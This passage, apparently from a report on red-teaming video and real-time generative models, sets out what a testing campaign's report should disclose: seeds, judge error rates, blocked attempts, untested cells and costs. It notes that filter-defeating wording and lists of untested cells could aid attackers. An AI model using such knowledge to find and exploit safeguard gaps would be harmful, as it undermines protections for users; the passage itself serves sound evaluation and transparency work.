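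Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the number of clips, the number of seeds or the judge's error rate, because these figures give an attacker almost no help. Wording that defeats a filter should stay private. A list of untested cells is more sensitive than the figures, since attackers could use it to find weak points. The developer can give the full list to an auditor or regulator and publish a summary.

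### What a campaign's report should state

The question bank that Feffer and colleagues propose asks about the version of the model, the existing safeguards, the resources spent and the plan for fixing what the testers find. Video needs several additions, especially on seeds. Wang found that using the same seed index for every prompt inflated the apparent benefit of a method for choosing generators by about 45%, because the method learned quirks of those seeds. A report on a video or real-time campaign should state:

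- the exact model version, which filters were active and what access the testers had
- the number of goals, distinct prompts and clips or sessions in each cell, including blocked attempts and any used to train an attacker
- the number of seeds per prompt, whether prompts shared them, and whether the final success rate comes from held-out seeds
- the judge, the frames and sound it received, and its error rates on the campaign's own outputs
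- how many outputs people reviewed and how the testers chose them
- each failure rate with its denominator and upper bound, and whether it is per goal or per attempt
- which stand-in tests removed prompts, and the result of an audit of the rejects
- which cells the testers merged, and which are empty because of cost, law, a missing feature or oversight
- the time and money spent, and whether the testers repeated the tests after each fix
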